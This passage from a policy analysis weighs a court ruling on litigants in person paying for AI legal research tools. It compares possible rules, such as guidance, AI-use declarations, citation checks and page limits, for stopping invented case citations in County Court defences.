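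This decision is the clearest judicial support so far for litigants in person using AI, but its scope is limited. The judge stressed that the cost of such subscriptions would not automatically be recoverable. The appeal depended on the meaning of a contract, so legal research mattered more than it would in a factual dispute, such as whether a roof leaked. The tenants faced serious consequences if they lost. They had used a specialist tool rather than a general or free chatbot, and their arguments were careful, reasonably focused and successful on the main point.

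Most County Court litigants could not repeat their success. In a small claim, where the rules allow only limited costs, the homeowner would probably recover nothing for a subscription even if she won. The ruling could also work against people without lawyers, since a builder who represented himself and lost a larger claim might have to pay for his opponent's software.

The judge also did not set a standard of accuracy for such tools. A specialist product may be more reliable, as Sargeant's review suggested, but a litigant who pays £1,488 for one could also trust it too much. The ruling therefore complements a rule on checking citations but can't replace one.

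### Comparing the options

The table compares the five possible rules, assuming the Council applied each on its own to everyone without a lawyer. It omits the Sweeting ruling because that ruling imposes no duty.

| Option | Does it catch errors? | Can a lay person comply? | Does it deter useful help? | What follows if they ignore it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language guidance | Only if people read it and check | Yes, if it names free websites | Little, unless it is too strict on privacy | Usually a reminder in New Zealand; possible costs in Singapore |
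| Declaration of AI use | Seldom, unless it includes a check of citations | Partly; people may not know what AI wrote | Probably some | Sanctions exist, but a Texas court declined to use them |
| Certificate about citations | Invented cases, if people check before they sign | Yes for existence, often not for relevance | Little, if it covers existence only | The judge can ask how they checked |
| General duty to verify | Only if people know how to check | Only with practical help | Possibly, if penalties are harsh | Rejected documents, excluded evidence or costs in Northern Ireland |
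| Five-page limit | Hardly any | Yes | No | Birss has not said |

Plain guidance is the obvious place to begin, since the courts service could issue it without waiting for a rule. It would work best if the service sent it with the claim form, so that litigants in person saw it before starting their defence.

Guidance won't help litigants who don't read it, which is the argument for also requiring a link to each case they cite. A box for the link on the defence form would prompt the homeowner to check that a case exists while she could still change her defence. If she left the box blank, the judge could ignore the case, and neither side would have to argue about whether she had used AI. The rules could also set a page limit, since links would address invented cases but not excessive length.

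A declaration of AI use would add the least, since the judge would still have to look up the cases. The general duty to verify is easier to defend in principle, because it gives the same weight to the builder's need for accurate documents as to the homeowner's need for help. But imposing it before people have instructions they can follow would mainly lead to more breaches.

The Council could recommend a pilot scheme in a few County Court centres, as the civil courts often try out new procedures this way. Some centres would send defendants the guidance, others would send the guidance and a form with a box for links, and the rest would carry on as before. Researchers could then check a sample of the defences for invented cases and count how many people filed no defence. If the box reduced false citations but more people filed no defence, the rule committee would know the size of both effects.
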